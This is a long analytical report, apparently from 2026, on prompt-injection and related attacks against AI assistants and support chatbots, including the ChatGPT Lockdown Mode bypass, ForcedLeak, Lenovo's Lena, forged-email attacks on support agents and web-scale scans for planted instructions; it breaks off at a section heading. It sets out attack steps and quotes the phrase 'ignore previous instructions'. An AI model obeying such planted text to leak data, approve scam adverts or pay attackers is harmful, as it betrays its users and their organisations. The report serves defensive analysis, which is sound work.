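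On 5 November Check Point revealed a way round ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview web pages it has written. Running a page's code inside the app is risky, so OpenAI put the preview in a sandbox made of frames, which are pages embedded in other pages. The sandbox was meant to stop the previewed page from contacting the outside without the user's consent. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT intercepted the page's attempts to open a popup window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed popups and let them run outside it. The researchers put another frame inside the page and opened the popup from there, where ChatGPT wasn't intercepting anything. The popup was then free of Lockdown Mode's restrictions and could send the chat to an attacker.

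Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* adds that the victim first had to chat with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that the attacker had set up and shared. The theft then needed no click in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, because it opened popups automatically. The popup could also display a fake ChatGPT update, but the victim would have had to click to download the malware.

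On 18 September, about seven weeks before the flaw became public, OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions that caused it. Check Point repeated its test and found that the technique no longer worked.

### Obedient models and ordinary bugs

These attacks combine two kinds of failure, and fixing either one would have prevented the Copilot leak. If the Teams service had refused to fetch outside addresses, Copilot would still have followed the email's instructions, but the image would not have loaded and the secret would not have leaked. Nobody could have used the Teams service to get at the company's files if Copilot had ignored the email.

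| Case | What the model did | What let the data out | Ordinary software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Followed an email and wrote secrets into an image address | A Microsoft Teams service | The link filter missed some links, and Teams fetched any address |
| ShadowLeak | Followed an email and opened an address containing personal data | The agent's own browsing tool | None needed |
| Check Point, September | Followed a shared chat, then a hidden note | OpenAI's package service | Different accounts could read each other's notes |
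| Grok | Decrypted instructions on a web page and followed them | A tool with internet access | None that Adversa describes |
| Lockdown Mode bypass | Showed a page prepared with the attacker's help | A popup window | The sandbox let popups escape |

Web developers have been fixing bugs like those in the last column for decades, and a company can test the repair. ShadowLeak and the Grok attack are more troubling because the model misused a tool that was working as intended. There was no separate bug to fix, so each company had to either restrict the tool or make the model harder to fool.

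It is less clear that ChatGPT disobeyed the user in the Lockdown Mode case, because a custom GPT is supposed to follow its creator's instructions, and here the creator was the attacker. Training ChatGPT to distrust web pages and emails might have made little difference.

A week earlier, Parameter Labs had described another flaw in the same preview feature. It showed that an attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation containing malicious code and send someone the link. One click on the preview ran the code with access to the victim's logged-in session, which was enough to take over the account, The Hacker News reported. This should be counted as an older type of website flaw rather than a prompt injection, because it didn't depend on the model following the attacker's instructions.

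### Closing the exits or training the model

EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier by wording its instructions as if for a human reader, and ShadowLeak got past the model's refusals after a few rewrites. Blocking the routes by which data can leave seems a better way to prevent theft, because it works however the attack is worded. Amazon did this with links, and OpenAI did it with Lockdown Mode.

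It is difficult to find every route by which data can leave an assistant. Since 2024, researchers have extracted data from Copilot or ChatGPT through clickable links, images, a browsing tool, a code container, a package service and a popup. OpenAI's engineers presumably didn't anticipate that notes on software packages could be used to send email data to a stranger, or they would have blocked it. After the Lockdown Mode bypass, Check Point said that "AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment around them". This is a fair criticism of the setting's first version, though the bypass required a custom GPT and a sandbox flaw, which is much more than a single email.

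Blocking the routes by which data can leak also doesn't prevent harm that involves no leak, such as deleted files or a false summary. Lockdown Mode prevents some of this on personal accounts by blocking changes to connected services, but a sentence planted in an uploaded contract could still change what ChatGPT tells the user about the contract. The only protections against that are a model that resists the planted sentence and a user who checks the contract.

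Microsoft has tried a third approach, keeping the planted text away from the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, its changes after EchoLeak included stripping images and the less common form of link from incoming outside content, and reportedly adding an option to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. They acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. An employee whose customers all write from outside the company could lose most of the assistant's usefulness.

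The strictest protections also remove useful features. Lockdown Mode disables ChatGPT's Agent Mode. Someone who uses ChatGPT to discuss confidential documents may hardly miss it, but a person who pays for ChatGPT to do their shopping needs it. OpenAI told Help Net Security's readers that Lockdown Mode "is not intended for everyone", and it is off by default. Users who leave it off depend more on the model's ability to recognise a bad instruction, so training the model to do this is worthwhile even if it never becomes fully reliable.

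## Tests and failures of customer-service chatbots

A customer-service chatbot is open to the public, so an attacker can usually just type into it and has no need to plant text.

Training a model to prioritise its user's instructions over text in an email doesn't help if the user is the attacker. The company has to verify who is typing, or limit what the chatbot will do for people it can't identify.

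Indirect attacks take longer because the attacker submits text through a web form, support ticket or help-desk message, and a model processes it later when the company's staff use it.

### From bad answers to changed accounts

A chatbot that can only write replies can't do much worse than give a bad answer. In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said, then got it to accept one dollar for a new car. This was direct prompt injection but not a breach, because no data leaked and the dealer didn't hand over the car.

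In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Nobody had attacked the chatbot; it had answered an honest question incorrectly. The two kinds of failure are easily grouped together. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026), for example, mentions jailbroken chatbots and invented company policies in the same sentence.

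More serious harm becomes possible when the bot can act. If it can look up orders, it may show one customer's records to another. If it can change an account, it may give the account away, and if it can send email, a fraudster may get to use the company's own address. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf*, advises companies to list every action their chatbot can take and to check each one separately. He points out that even a bot with no injection problem can do harm if it acts without checking who is asking. (Heaton's consultancy sells this kind of review, but the advice is sound.)

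### ForcedLeak: from a web form to customer records

The clearest case of indirect prompt injection involves Agentforce, which companies use to build AI agents on top of their Salesforce customer records. In 2025, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found a way to steal those records and named it ForcedLeak. Companies were vulnerable if they used Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that turns each entry in a public web form into a sales lead.

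1. The attacker fills in the form like any potential customer, but puts instructions in the box for a description. Apostol (2025), in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, describes this as the start of the attack. ("CRM" stands for customer relationship management, the software that holds the records.)
2. An employee later asks the agent about that lead, and the agent reads the description along with the question.
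3. The planted text looks like a short questionnaire. According to Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, it mixes innocent questions, including one about mixing colours, with a request for the email addresses of the company's leads.
4. The last item asks for a picture at the end of the answer, with the email addresses written into the picture's web address, so they leak when the employee's browser loads it, as in EchoLeak.

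Salesforce's pages could load images only from approved sites, which should have stopped the last step. But the registration of one approved domain had expired, and Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk* reports that the researchers bought the domain for about $5.

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce patches critical ForcedLeak* (2025). By 8 September Salesforce was enforcing a list of trusted addresses. It also took back the expired domain. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

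ForcedLeak was a proof of concept. Apostol's headline describes the flaw as exposing customer data, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* is more precise, writing that it "could have allowed" theft. The first half of the attack is worrying because it relies on ordinary activity. Companies want strangers to fill in these forms, and sales staff ask about new leads all day. The second half needed a domain that had lapsed through bad luck or poor maintenance.

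Salesforce told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce customers, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. That blocks the method Noma used to send data out, though planted text might still distort what the agent tells a salesperson about a lead.

### Lena and the support agent's browser

In a second case, the attacker typed into the chat window, but the person at risk was an employee. In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, described a flaw in Lena, the ChatGPT-powered chatbot on Lenovo's website. The attack took one message of about 400 characters. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot* explains that the message opened with a normal question about a laptop, then asked for the answer in several formats, including HTML (the code that web pages are written in), and ended by insisting on an image.

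Lena complied, and its answer contained code the researchers had chosen. Lenovo's chat page ran that code when it should have displayed it as text. This is cross-site scripting, an old type of web flaw in which an outsider's code runs in someone else's browser as though it belonged to the site.

The attacker could then ask for a human. When a support agent opened the conversation, the code also ran in the agent's browser and captured their session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep someone logged in, according to the Cybernews report in the AI Incident Database. According to *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025), an attacker with a support agent's cookie could enter the support system without a password and read live chats.

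Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) adds that an attacker might then have moved through Lenovo's network or installed a back door. The researchers did neither, and they reported the flaw to Lenovo, which took steps to protect its systems.

The injection was necessary in this attack because the code could reach the support agent only through Lena's answers. But the web page was the better place to fix the problem. If the page had handled Lena's answers as plain text, the support agent would have seen only a strange reply.

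Rehme, Piontek and Marx, of the security firm SRLabs, write that the worst vulnerabilities in company AI assistants often have nothing to do with prompt injection and lie instead in the systems around the model. One such weakness can affect many companies, because few of them build their own chatbot. In *Wild Chatbots*, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues studied 20 plugins that let site owners add a ready-made chatbot to a page. Eight of the plugins, used on more than 1,500 websites, shared a weakness.

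Varonis, a data-security firm, found a critical flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building customer-service bots. Google has patched the flaw, which could have let attackers take over conversations and trick customers into giving up sensitive information, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026).

Outsiders may never learn whether a company fixed the flaws found in its chatbot. A security firm found flaws in Eurostar's chatbot and fell out with the company over how the firm had reported them. In CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, the firm complains that it still doesn't know whether Eurostar fixed them all.

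### When an email address counts as proof of identity

Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends by attacking AI customer-service agents and collecting bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. He presented his methods at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) is the written version. De Ceukelaire helped to found its publisher, Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes and benefits if companies worry about their chatbots. The bounties are still some evidence that the flaws were real, since companies don't usually pay for flaws they don't believe in.

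One attack used a common chatbot feature, the offer to email the customer a transcript of the chat. An attacker can get the bot to write something misleading and then have the transcript emailed to someone else. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire admit that most security teams wouldn't rush to fix this.

The problem became more serious with a bot that let customers continue the chat by email. The bot identified customers by the "From" line, which a sender can fake. De Ceukelaire emailed the bot a simple prompt, using the victim's address as the sender. The bot then sent the victim a phishing email from the company's real support address, so checking the sender would not have exposed the fraud.

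The same mistake is worse if the bot can disclose a billing statement or transfer money. The bot's reply would normally go to the real customer, but with some bots De Ceukelaire could get a copy by CCing himself on the forged email.

Many mail systems now reject forged senders, so he also looked for ways around this. One was to send a message with two "From" addresses. The mail system checked the first address, which was the attacker's own, and accepted the message. The bot then looked up the account belonging to the second address, which was the victim's.

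Another attack used the victim's out-of-office reply. The attacker sends the victim an email that appears to come from the company's support address, with an instruction to the bot as its subject line. The automatic reply goes to the support address and repeats the subject, so the bot receives a genuine email from its customer with the attacker's instruction at the top. The victim doesn't have to do anything, but they must be away and their mail system must accept the forged email.

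In most of these attacks, the bot interpreted the message correctly and did what a customer could reasonably ask, but it did so for someone other than that customer. A model that ignored every planted instruction would have made the same mistake, because a request to see one's own bill isn't suspicious.

One of the methods is clearly indirect injection. Suppose an AI agent watches a company's support inbox, and the company has an account on X. The attacker, posing as X, emails the inbox instructions for handling the next message from that sender. The attacker then asks X to reset the company's password. X sends a real login code to the inbox, and the agent follows the instructions by opening a web address that contains the code. The attacker controls that address, so they can read the code and log in as the company. Brave's attack on Comet used a login code in a similar way, but this attack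 works without anyone asking the agent for anything.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't name the companies or say how many bots they tested or how much bounty money each method earned, and several of their examples use a made-up firm. Their work is good evidence that some live support agents had flaws like these, but it doesn't show what share of companies had them.

### Fooling the person who approves

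A company might answer all this by having an employee approve anything important. De Ceukelaire's last group of attacks was aimed at that employee.

An email can contain both a formatted and a plain-text version of its message. Mail programs normally show people the formatted version, but an AI agent may read the plain-text one. An attacker can therefore show an employee an ordinary password reset request while giving the agent an instruction in the plain text, and neither would normally check the other version.

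In another example, the attacker emailed a forged conversation in which the company's support team agreed to a refund. Support software often splits the quoted lines in an email into separate messages, each labelled with its supposed author. The software displayed the forged reply as a real message from staff, and the agent treated it as approval for a refund of $4,200.

Attackers can also target other customers by planting false information in the material a bot searches. For example, a stranger could post a forum comment on a company's website about a discount code that doesn't exist. If the company's software collects pages from the site without separating official policy from forum comments, the bot may quote the code to a customer and cite the company's site as the source.

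Ayoub and De Ceukelaire conclude that human oversight doesn't make systems inherently safer. Like security engineers generally, I would make the narrower claim that approval offers little protection when the attacker controls what the approver sees. A support tool would defeat the first two tricks if it showed staff exactly the text the agent had read and recorded approvals where an email couldn't affect them.

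### Instagram accounts for the asking

Criminals have already used a support chatbot to take over many accounts. Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026, partly to help people who had lost access to their accounts. At the end of May, instructions for abusing the assistant spread on Telegram.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method, based on a video the hackers released. The attacker used a VPN to appear near the target's home town. They started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker set a new password.

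The victims included the Obama White House account, cosmetics chain Sephora and John Bentivegna, the senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force. The hackers posted pro-Iranian images on some accounts. They also targeted short usernames, which collectors buy, and claimed to have taken names worth more than $500,000.

Meta told the state of Maine that the attack may have affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* explains that Meta counted people whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose account someone had then probably entered. In some cases that person may have been the owner, so the figure is closer to a maximum than to a minimum, which is how this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*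 presents it.

According to the Maine filing, the incident began on 17 April. Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May and switched the tool off the same day, so the abuse may have lasted just over six weeks. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that users were still losing accounts two days later, and that people in the Telegram groups claimed the method still worked.

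The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls the attack a prompt injection at its core, because the model couldn't distinguish a harmless request from a malicious one. But Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, states that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that because of a bug, a separate piece of code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI of blame, but the explanation fits the video. The attackers made the same request that a locked-out owner would make, without overriding any instructions or disguising what they wanted, and a model can't distinguish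 an attacker from an owner by the wording alone.

On the public evidence, weak identity checks were therefore the cause. The attack involved no planted text. A fixed rule that sent codes only to the address already on file would have stopped it however the hackers phrased their request, while a model better at resisting injection probably would not have. The attack would count as direct injection if Meta had instructed the assistant to verify owners and the hackers had persuaded it not to, but Meta hasn't published the assistant's instructions.

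The Decoder also reports that the hackers bypassed two-factor authentication, but Meta says that accounts with it were safe. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said the same. Meta and the hackers are probably right, because they have little reason to tell the same false story.

The Instagram case affected thousands of people outside any test, and the company confirmed it. However, the attack did not require prompt injection, so it should be counted as harm done through an AI chatbot rather than as a prompt injection breach.

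Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security to expect many more attacks of this kind. He compared the bots with human support staff, whom fraudsters have long talked into handing over accounts. The comparison is fair, but by putting the identity check in ordinary code, a company can take the decision away from a bot more easily than from a person. Meta promised to do that before bringing the tool back. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a Swedish report written in the autumn, says the same account-recovery feature is due to reach more countries.

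## Planted instructions found on the public web

The criminals who took over Instagram accounts asked Meta's chatbot for them and planted no text. Researchers have searched public web pages for instructions planted for AI systems and have found thousands. Most are meant to disrupt or turn away the software that collects pages for AI companies, and others are meant to promote a business or play a joke. A small share are meant to get money or secrets, or to have files deleted. These studies count pieces of text, so they don't show how many people lost anything.

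### A billion pages and a list of phrases

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their sample contained 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so they compiled 3,963 telltale phrases, mostly variations on "ignore previous instructions", and used software to search for all of them at once.

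The software found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers counted any match in a page's technical headers as a planted instruction, since such wording has no innocent use there. Two reviewers sorted the rest, often labelling near-identical matches as a group. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000.

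They then added 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Because those searches targeted the suspicious phrases directly, their results help describe planted text but can't be used to measure how common it is. The full collection has 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts.

People copy one another's wording, so 54 templates (sentences with a blank for the topic or the number) account for 95% of the instances. The most common, found on 373 hosts, is an instruction to the model to return random numbers. But a large count can also come from a single site. One host had 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to a different website. The number of hosts is therefore usually a better guide than the number of instances to how many people are planting instructions, except on job boards and marketplaces, where one host carries text from many contributors.

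Much of the text is also older than the products it might now affect. Khodayari and colleagues looked for archived copies of the affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those they found already contained planted instructions. The copies date from a year before OpenAI launched Atlas, so whoever wrote the instructions can't have had its agent in mind.

### What the instructions ask for

The table lists the aims Khodayari and colleagues assigned to the instructions in their full collection. One instruction can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

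| Aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

The study classes the first row as offensive, which is fair from a crawler operator's point of view. But a blogger who tells visiting AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times is probably trying to protect the blog. The instructions in the collection mainly targeted crawlers and scrapers, and most of them would at worst give a person using an AI browser a useless summary.

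Of the 13 attempts to obtain secrets, nine targeted the model's system prompt and four targeted things like access keys. One was an instruction to email the model's data to the site's author. Another 157 instances, counted in the table's first row, contained commands such as deleting a database. Together these make at most 170 attempts at theft or destruction, since some may overlap, or 1.1% of the collection. Counting every promotional instruction as hostile would raise the share to at most 11%. I think the lower figure is the relevant one for breaches, since a biased product recommendation can cost someone money but doesn't expose their accounts.

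Google reported similar findings in April 2026. It also scanned Common Crawl, using monthly editions of 2–3 billion pages each. It again searched for known phrases first. Google then used its Gemini model to classify what the text was for and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

Google published categories with examples, but no totals. Some site owners hid jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include extra context for readers, which Google considered benign. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors, and one of those instructions seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Many sites had instructions telling AI systems to stay away. One was set up to lure them to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their time.

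Google found a few malicious instructions. Some would have deleted all the files on the user's machine if an assistant had carried them out, but Google thought they were unlikely to work. The example it gave of attempted data theft looked like a site owner's experiment.

By then, researchers had published several working methods for stealing data through an AI assistant. Google saw no significant use of them or of other advanced attacks. This is fairly good evidence that, up to February 2026, criminals weren't planting those attacks widely on ordinary public pages. Google makes an AI browser and might prefer a reassuring result, but it also predicted that attacks would soon grow in number and sophistication.

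That prediction rests partly on a 32% rise in malicious instructions between the November 2025 and February 2026 editions. Google gives no starting number, so the rise could mean 32 more detections or several thousand. It also doesn't say how many sites were responsible, and a single site that added a malicious line to hundreds of its pages could produce a rise of this size. The figure is a reason to repeat the scan, but it isn't enough evidence to project a trend.

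### Text that many agents never receive

About 70% of the instances in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. More than half of all instances, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, the technical notes that a web server sends with a page. Site owners had invented header fields for the purpose, most often "X-AI". Other instances were in code comments or the structured descriptions that websites provide for search engines.

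Even text in the body of a page was usually hidden from human readers. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, only 236 instances were visible to an ordinary visitor, and another 1,583 had disappeared.

A header is a reasonable place to put a message meant for software, so text hidden there isn't necessarily malicious. Headers are also a poor place to attack an AI browser, because an agent that reads the displayed page or a screenshot never receives them. A large part of the planted text on the web therefore can't affect such an agent.

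When the text gets through, models seldom follow it. In the summary trials described earlier, each model saw 100 planted instructions in four forms: plain text, the page's code, the full server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as displayed. Across all four forms, the models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, the two models whose makers don't publish their size, did so in 5 of 800.

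Plain text was the riskiest form, probably because stripping out the code also removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. The 1.6% probably understates how persuasive these instructions are. When the code or headers were included, some pages were too long for the smaller models, so 20% to 26% of those trials ended in an error and counted as failed attacks. An instruction that appeared only in a header also could not work in the plain-text version.

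### Pages that an agent really opened

Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe++, the benchmark behind the adaptive attacks described earlier, from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The agent was probably Perplexity's, since the company employs several of the researchers. Crawlers, by contrast, collect pages whether or not anyone uses them. The researchers kept each planted instruction unchanged and rewrote the personal and identifying material around it.

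The selection went through several steps:

1. A classifier working alongside the agent had flagged about 603,000 pages as possible injections. The researchers kept all of them.
2. They added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 suspicious patterns of wording.
3. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 candidates.
4. Three language models judged each candidate twice. A page stayed in if at least four of the six votes found an "operative" injection, meaning an instruction that tries to divert an agent from its task.

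That left 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of the candidates. Every candidate had already triggered an alarm, so 5.3% isn't the share of all web pages that contain an attack. Estimating that share would require the total number of pages the agent read, which the paper doesn't give. If the agent had read a billion pages, for example, the share would be about 0.006%.

The 5.3% figure is more useful for judging the classifier's warnings. Even if the classifier had flagged all 58,036 pages, they would make up at most about 11% of the different pages it flagged. So by the three models' standard, roughly nine in ten of its warnings were false.

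The raw number works out at about 150 different pages a day, and a working agent had opened each of them while doing something for a user. Neither Common Crawl study can show that agents opened the pages it found. But Chen and colleagues don't report what the agent did on those original visits, so the collection doesn't show how many real users had agents that obeyed the instructions.

The live collection drew on a wider range of sources than a public crawl covers. Later quality checks reduced it to 32,187 pages, of which 36% came from news sites and blogs, 17% were shared documents and 15% came from forums. It also included 651 email pages and 69 checkout pages. Common Crawl skips anything behind a login, so it would miss most of the email pages, and email lets an attacker choose the victim.

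The aims look much more dangerous than those in the crawl studies. BrowseSafe++ labels 43% of its injections as seeking an unauthorised action, 34% as disrupting the user's task and 18% as exfiltrating data. The remaining 5% cover misinformation, lasting changes to the agent's stored information or settings, and attempts to spread.

Those percentages include 6,488 examples that Chen and colleagues carried over from an older benchmark, and the published counts by aim don't separate these from the examples found on live pages. There were 6,887 exfiltration attempts in total, so their share of the live collection could be anywhere from 1.2% (399 attempts), if every older example was an exfiltration attempt, to 21%, if none was. At least 10,219 examples aimed at unauthorised actions must have come from live pages, nearly a third of the live collection.

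These may not all be attacks. Language models decided what counted as an injection, and people checked only about a tenth of the pages, after rewriting. Some of the instructions may also have been written by security testers, who produce the same kind of text as criminals when they try out an agent. Some of the live injections follow the pattern of InjecAgent, an academic test set, which suggests that researchers wrote or inspired them.

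A model could also easily mistake saved prompts in shared documents for injections. Many people keep prompts for their own chatbots in documents, and these often begin by giving the model a role. "Role manipulation" was the most common type of injection in BrowseSafe++, with 9,672 examples, but the published data doesn't show how many of them were saved prompts.

### A scam advert and other suspicious pages

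Security firms have published smaller collections that focus on the worst cases. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) uses data from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against malicious websites and AI attacks.

Its main example is a scam page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI system checking adverts to approve it. The page contained 24 attempts at this, using tiny or transparent text, encoded words and several languages, so that at least one might get through. Someone had labelled the methods in the page's code.

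Unlike most of the text in the crawls, this was plainly written to cheat people. If the AI reviewer approves the advert, the victims are the people who see it and buy the glasses. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in actual use.

Other pages tried to make the agent spend money. One told it to buy running shoes, another asked for a donation, and two sites told it to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. The shoe page claimed that the purchase was part of a test, which may have been true or may have been a trick to persuade the model.

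Unit 42 rates these cases by what the author wanted, because it has little information on which techniques succeed. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore gets the top rating, "critical", as does a personal website's footer that combines a copyright notice with a request for company contact details. The ratings are a reasonable way to rank possible damage, but readers may take a list with several "critical" entries to mean that several companies had a critical incident.

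On 22 April 2026, Forcepoint, another security company, published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes instructions that the company's researchers found on live websites while looking for threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the aims of the instructions included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services. Sewani told the magazine that the impact depends on what the AI is allowed to do, and that a browser AI that can only summarise is "low-risk".

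These ten can't simply be added to Unit 42's cases, because Forcepoint and Unit 42 both found the same page on one of the two sites that asked for $5,000. OffSeq's threat database lists that site among the domains from Forcepoint's report.

Google and Forcepoint published their studies in the same week. Forcepoint searched for threats and reported ten, while Google looked at billions of pages and found mostly pranks, promotion and requests for AI agents to stay away. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered both studies, exaggerated when it described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for these agents.

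### Links that ask an assistant to remember

In 2026, Microsoft reported a different technique in the "Summarize with AI" links on some websites. These links can open the reader's assistant with a request already written. The reader expects a summary of the page, but the request also tells the assistant to favour the company behind the website in future. If the assistant stores that preference in memory, it may affect the advice the reader gets about something else weeks later.

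When a user clicks a link that contains an instruction, the model receives it as the user's own request, so an attacker doesn't have to hide it in a page for an agent to find. A model trained to distrust web pages may have no reason to distrust this request, much as Atlas could mistake a malformed link for something its user had typed. The instruction also doesn't need a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", so a search for such phrases would probably miss it.

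The obvious motive is marketing, so this is closer to hidden advertising than to theft. It could still do real damage if the planted preference concerned an investment or a medical treatment, and the user would have little chance of tracing the advice back to a link they once clicked. Unlike most people who plant text, a company that pays for such links can plausibly earn a return on its money, and the product only has to behave normally for that to happen.

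### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from where the researchers looked and how they decided what to keep.

| Source | Where the material came from | What it counted | What it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl edition, plus targeted searches | 15,387 planted instructions | Unusual wording, other languages, images, pages behind a login |
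| Google | Several Common Crawl editions | Categories and a relative rise, but no total | Unusual wording, most social media, pages behind a login |
| Chen and colleagues | Suspicious pages that an agent had read | 58,036 pages judged to contain an injection | Pages that set off no alarm |
| Unit 42 | A security company's own data | Selected cases | Ordinary cases that make a poor example |

The choice of search phrases affects which injections a study finds. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their instances tried to override the model's task, but they had searched largely for sentences that do so. In BrowseSafe++, which also used a classifier to pick out pages, only 11% of the injections are of the type called "ignore previous". The two studies sort their material differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a phrase search misses many injections.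 Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

Searching Common Crawl for standard injection phrases may miss the most capable attackers in particular. The EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's filter with an email that was written as if to a human reader and contained none of those phrases. A malicious site can also show its planted text only to visitors that look like AI agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this.

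The trends also differ. Google's malicious category grew by 32% from November 2025 to February 2026. In BrowseSafe++, the number of distinct live injections fell from 13,500 in the last quarter of 2025 to 4,281 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 7,437 in the second. The collection depended on what the agent's users opened and what the researchers sampled, so the fall doesn't mean attackers lost interest. Neither series can show whether planted instructions are becoming more common across the web.

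Chen and colleagues classified each live injection by its type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. A filter trained on examples from 2025 would therefore encounter some attacks unlike any in its training data, though many of the new combinations may only be old wording in a new place.

### What has to happen after the text is there

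The intent behind the page that asks for $5,000 is unusually clear. Its author gets paid only if an agent with access to a well-funded PayPal account opens the page, obeys the hidden text and gets past any confirmation request from the browser or PayPal. Unit 42 describes the instruction and where it was hidden, but does not report that anyone paid.

Any of those steps could have failed every time, and someone who finds the page later can't tell, because it looks the same whether no agent ever visited or a hundred agents paid. The page's author could check the PayPal account, PayPal could look for unusual payments, and a browser maker could search its logs for visits, but a crawler can't do any of these.

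Scans of the public web can also miss real attacks. A thief who emails planted instructions to one company's staff leaves nothing there to find, and one who uses a web page can take it down the same afternoon. Common Crawl publishes monthly editions, so it could easily miss a page that was online for a few hours. These studies are therefore much better at finding a blogger's permanent message to crawlers than a short campaign against people's accounts.

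## Reported incidents with real victims

Incident reports are more direct evidence of harm than planted text on a web page because they begin with a loss or an intrusion that somebody noticed. Three English-language searches of news from September 2026 onwards, with ten results each, found no breach that a victim, vendor or regulator had attributed to prompt injection in an AI browser or chatbot.

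Thirty search results are weak evidence that something hasn't happened. The searches could have missed a report in another language, a court filing, or a breach notice that described a theft without using the term "prompt injection". They would also miss victims who never learned how their data got out.

The closest confirmed case involved Cline, a coding tool. The table compares it with other incidents that might be counted by mistake. Levels run from 1 (a proof of concept) to 5 (a major public breach), and "none" means that planted instructions played no known part.

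| Case | Who confirmed it | Known effect | Was injection necessary? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February 2026 | Cline | About 4,000 downloads of a package that installed unwanted software | Very probably | 4 |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Amazon | None, because the planted prompt failed to run | No, the attacker got in another way | 2 |
| File in a Downloads folder, 2026 | The security firm that found it | One customer, no meaningful damage | Yes, for the attack as planned | 2, perhaps 3 |
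| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Salesloft | Theft of business records, possibly from more than 700 organisations | No | None |
| AI companies' own agents, 2026 | The companies | Intrusions into company and government systems | No | None |
| Bee Cheng Hiang, April 2026 | Singapore's data protection regulator | More than 95,000 email addresses exposed | No | None |

### From an issue title to Cline's release system

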